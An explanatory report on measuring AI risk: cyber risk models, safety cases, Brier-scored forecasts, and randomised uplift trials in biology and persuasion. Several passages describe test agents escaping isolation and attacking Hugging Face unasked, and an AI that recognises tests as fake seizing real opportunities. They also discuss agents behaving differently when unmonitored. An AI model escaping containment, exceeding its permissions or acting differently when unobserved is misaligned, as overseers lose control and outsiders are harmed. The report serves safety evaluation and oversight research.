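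SaferAI, the non-profit that rates developers' safety frameworks, has published nine risk models for cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps taken from a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. Experts estimate how much an AI system would help at each step, given its performance on hacking benchmarks. They use the Delphi method, in which they give estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. A program then draws a value for each quantity from its estimated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a range for the total risk.

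Multiplying uncertain estimates quickly widens the range of the result. In the hospital example, suppose each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 3^√4 = 9, which puts the yearly harm between $11 million and $900 million. If the experts share a mistaken belief that pushes all four estimates the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81.

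A comparison of harm with and without AI is more reliable than an estimate of total harm. In this example, AI doesn't change the damage from one successful attack, so an error in that figure cancels out of the comparison, as does an error in the original number of gangs. Neither error affects the estimate that AI multiplies the harm by 2.16. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs mostly that estimate, but decisions about how much to spend on protecting hospitals require the total.

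The weakest part of SaferAI's approach is the step from a benchmark score to a probability. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, object to treating a test's failure rate as a probability of harm, because a probability in engineering has to account for the conditions of use and for failures that depend on one another. SaferAI expects its experts to adjust for these factors using their own judgment. Their estimates have not yet been compared with real attacks, so the link between score and harm remains an informed opinion.

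A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a company or regulator will accept. Engineering standards already include such limits. IEC 61508, for example, defines four levels of reliability for safety equipment, and the strictest allows dangerous failure fewer than once in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed. Most AI developers instead set thresholds for what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a known weapon. These thresholds describe an attribute of the model and leave out how many people would try to use it for harm and what would stop them.

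A risk threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a hundred people. A developer's best estimate for its model is 1 in 30,000, which could be off by a factor of nine in either direction. The model passes on the best estimate but fails on the upper bound, which is about 1 in 3,300. Without a rule set in advance, the developer could look at both results and choose the one that passes.

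### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim is supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence such as test results, logs or a risk model. British regulators have long required operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms to produce safety cases, which puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information.

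The main claim in a safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests might have been that the tests could not harm outsiders. The supporting claims would have been that the agents could not reach the internet, that they could not work together, and that staff would stop a run that went wrong. Writing the argument down would have made it easier to attack. A reviewer could have asked whether the first two supporting claims depended on the same piece of software, as they did. The events of May contradicted both, and on a strict reading the tests should have stopped until somebody repaired the argument.

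That is the best reason to want safety cases for AI, and it depends on people reopening the case when new evidence comes in. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that safety cases report measurements over time under realistic conditions. They worry that repeated good experiences lead people to trust a system, while severe failures are too rare to correct that trust.

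Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been finished only a year or so earlier. A public inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI developer that already wants to release a model would be tempted to start from the same assumption of safety. Even if safety cases are a good idea, the number completed is an activity proxy.

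### The precedent of cyber's loss formulas

Cybersecurity has tried to put numbers on future losses before. In 1979 the US National Bureau of Standards told federal agencies to calculate an annual loss expectancy for their computer systems:

annual loss expectancy = loss per event × events per year

The formula is correct, but few agencies had any data on how often the events occurred, so people guessed. A $3 million loss expected once in 30 years comes to $100,000 a year, and so does a $30 million loss expected once in 300 years. A decade without either loss would be weak evidence against the first estimate and almost none against the second. People could therefore choose a frequency that justified the budget they wanted. Critics of AI risk models suspect that the same will happen with estimates of catastrophe, which involve more steps that people can adjust.

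If a risk model's final estimate for the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, nobody will be able to check it in time for the answer to matter.

But a model with steps makes other predictions that can be checked much sooner. Suppose two experts estimate how often an agent will get out of a certain test environment. One gives 10% and the other 30%. In 100 trials, agents get out 30 times. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting an escape as 1 and a failure to escape as 0, and lower is better:

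first expert: 0.3 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25

second expert: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

After a few dozen questions like this, a developer would know whose estimates deserve more weight. Such forecasts can be checked, as EPSS's are, unlike the unfalsifiable security claims that Herley described. The original loss formula had no comparable check.

Later steps can be tested too, even if no real event has reached them. The NRC scored Catawba by assuming that the first two barriers had failed and estimating the chance that the rest would fail too. A developer can run drills on the same principle, for example by giving a test agent internet access inside a copy of the real network and measuring how long staff take to notice. Hugging Face could slip a harmless but suspicious change into its own review queue and see whether a reviewer catches it. If the risk model predicted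 detection within an hour and it took a week, the estimate for every path that includes that step would need to change.

The nuclear programme is a feedback loop of this kind. Its analysts use real events to correct the plant models, including assumptions about how failures depend on one another and how often operators recover. This answers part of the 1978 committee's complaint about WASH-1400, since operating experience now tests many branches of the trees even though there has been only one accident.

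Drills cannot measure some steps, such as how many people would release a pathogen if they had one, or whether an AI system that recognised every test as fake would seize a real opportunity. If a developer knew the probability of every other step to within 20% but could only place one of these between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, the overall estimate would still span a factor of more than a thousand. An expert who does well on questions about test environments may also have no special insight into terrorists.

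A developer can still use a risk model with one unknown step to reduce risk, because halving the probability of any other step halves the probability of the whole path, whatever the unknown value is. But the developer can't use that model to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator who receives a single figure for the whole path should ask which step was never tested.

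## Randomised trials of how much AI helps with harmful tasks

A risk model for misuse requires an estimate of how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success. Experts have mostly relied on judgement for this estimate, but researchers can measure it for some tasks. They choose a safe stand-in for the harmful task, randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, and compare the results. The improvement with AI is called uplift. If 10% of people succeed with only the internet and 15% succeed when they also have AI, the uplift is five percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

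Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined. It gives researchers a proper comparison group, which made the phishing-training trials informative and which most AI safety metrics lack. For example, a successful jailbreak shows what a model told a user but not what the user could have found without it. If everything useful in the answer is also in a textbook, the uplift may be close to zero, even though a grader would mark the answer as dangerous.

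### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to learn the main steps in making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach the goals or which materials to use.

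The control group of 76 people could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the control group (6.6%).

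The partial results suggested more benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets past one step of a task is more likely to reach the next.

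The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial (the other two were measuring RNA and measuring small volumes of liquid). They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

In the logs, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, which may partly explain why they did not help more. About 40% of the AI group also never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

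### What the wide interval permits

The interval is consistent with anything from AI making a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed at a task, perhaps by giving bad advice, to making success more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift on a typical task with those models, but it doesn't rule out either no help or a doubling. The estimate for the main outcome is even less precise, with a ratio of 0.79 and an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

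The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than anyone had expected. When the researchers planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With the planned rates, n is about 72, close to the 75 the researchers aimed for. If p₁ is the 6.6% they observed and AI doubles it to 13.2%, n is about 350. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size. A developer who cited the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices would badly overstate its result.

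The estimate of uplift also goes out of date quickly. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and people have probably become better at using AI since then. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models.

The control group's result should last longer, since it measures what novices can do with only the internet. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Both forecasts were far too high, and researchers planning the next trial now have a measured baseline.

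### Developers' own trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic has since run exercises with 2026 models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the best-controlled one, in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors and wrote significantly better instructions than those with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect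 set would be hard to carry out in a laboratory.

These results are hard to interpret because each group had only about ten people. Users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task, but the difference could be due to chance, and the Opus 4.5 group also had four days rather than three to fit in its 16 hours.

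Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes further exercises. Not all of the exercises in the two cards had a group working without AI:

| Exercise | People with AI | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virus instructions, Mythos Preview | 12 biologists | 6 biologists with only the internet |
| Catastrophe scenario, Mythos Preview | 10 biologists | None reported |
| Catastrophe scenario, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | None reported |
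| Protecting rice from an engineered disease, Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Graders' estimate |

Anthropic calls both catastrophe scenarios "uplift trials", but neither had a comparison group, so any estimate of the uplift is a judgement. In the rice exercise, the teams finished in 16 hours work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The graders' average was 72.5 days, which at eight hours a day makes the teams about 36 times as fast. But forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated the success of people without AI by almost a factor of two, and these graders could have been as far off, in either direction.

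Anthropic also found that two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams with specialists. It suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which may be right, but nobody tested whether the specialists would have won without the model. In a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to run larger evaluations with people and to commission independent assessments.

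### From question sets to uplift

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work through eight sets of biology problems with or without AI. This design falls between giving a model a set of questions, which is much cheaper, and putting 153 people in a laboratory. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 people with programming experience. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it.

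The lowest plausible uplift in this study is about the same as the highest plausible uplift in the laboratory trial, even though many of the models were the same. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things in different people, but it suggests that help with written problems carries over poorly to laboratory work. Models working alone also often scored higher than the novices using them, so a model's own score is a poor guide to how well a novice will do with its help.

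Some question sets test AI models without any human participants. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the US government's AI standards centre, recently renamed CAISSI. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that one aim was to study "how much uplift that a novice can get" from a model. Scale AI tested roughly 30 models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

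FedScoop's article does not mention any test of novices, with or without AI. A model that scores 67% would add little if novices with a search engine could answer 60% of the questions, but it might add a great deal if they could answer only 10%. DualChem may still be useful for studying safeguards. Scale AI found that models usually answered even when they had identified a question as having both harmful and harmless uses, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

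To turn such scores into estimates of uplift, researchers would first have to give the questions to novices with and without AI. They would then have to test several models with different scores in practical trials that use safe chemicals. If uplift rose steadily with the score, they could forecast the next model's uplift from its score and check the forecast with another trial. The post for METR proposes something similar for biology, with a trial about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each new model.

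With about 350 people in each group, testing three models against one control group would require about 1,400 participants, nine times as many as in the laboratory trial. Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured how far people got through the steps instead of whether they completed them all, but they would then have to show that getting further makes a finished weapon more likely.

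Even a precise estimate of uplift does not measure harm, and for now the link between the two rests entirely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

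### Persuasion measured in donations

Persuasion is much easier to study than virus-making because researchers can safely let attempts at persuasion succeed. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. The researchers randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI system that talked about something unrelated. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

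Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

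This trial measured what people did with their money. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. A developer who tested only whether a model changes people's opinions could therefore pick the wrong model as the most persuasive.

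Random assignment can also help explain an effect. In a separate experiment on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues made AI systems write as slowly and as briefly as champion debaters. The systems' advantage over debaters coached against AI fell from 4.1 points to zero, so it probably came from how much the systems could write.

The result for charitable giving may not carry over to fraud, the nearest harmful equivalent. People who give away some of a £1 bonus may be far more careful with their savings. The participants had also agreed to chat with a stranger for pay, whereas a fraudster first has to get a reply. The effect may not last either. When the researchers gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

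The conversations lasted about ten minutes each, or roughly 480 hours in total. The novices spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and their trial gave a much less precise result. Trials are therefore most practical for harms that involve a short, common act, such as replying to a scam.

### Limits of uplift trials

Skilled staff are harder to find than money for these trials. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, according to the post for METR. Some of the trial's money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models. Hong and colleagues report that their funders had no authority over the design. They also registered the main outcome in advance, which left less room to pick a flattering result.

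Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so every trial in this area uses a substitute task, which can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be. The novices were given a working laboratory and materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this, but could practise for years, while the novices could not study at home.

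Experts may be a greater danger than novices, and they are harder to test. Few are available, and it is difficult to define success at inventing something new without encouraging participants to invent a weapon. Twice-yearly trials would also come too late for open-weight models, because a developer that gets a worrying result can tighten the safeguards only on models it hosts.

An uplift trial also needs a person who is trying to do the task. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so researchers had no user whose success they could compare with and without AI. For harm that AI systems start themselves, researchers can randomise the safeguards instead, such as by switching on a monitor for half of an agent's test runs. The result would apply to real work only if the agent behaves the same way there as in tests.
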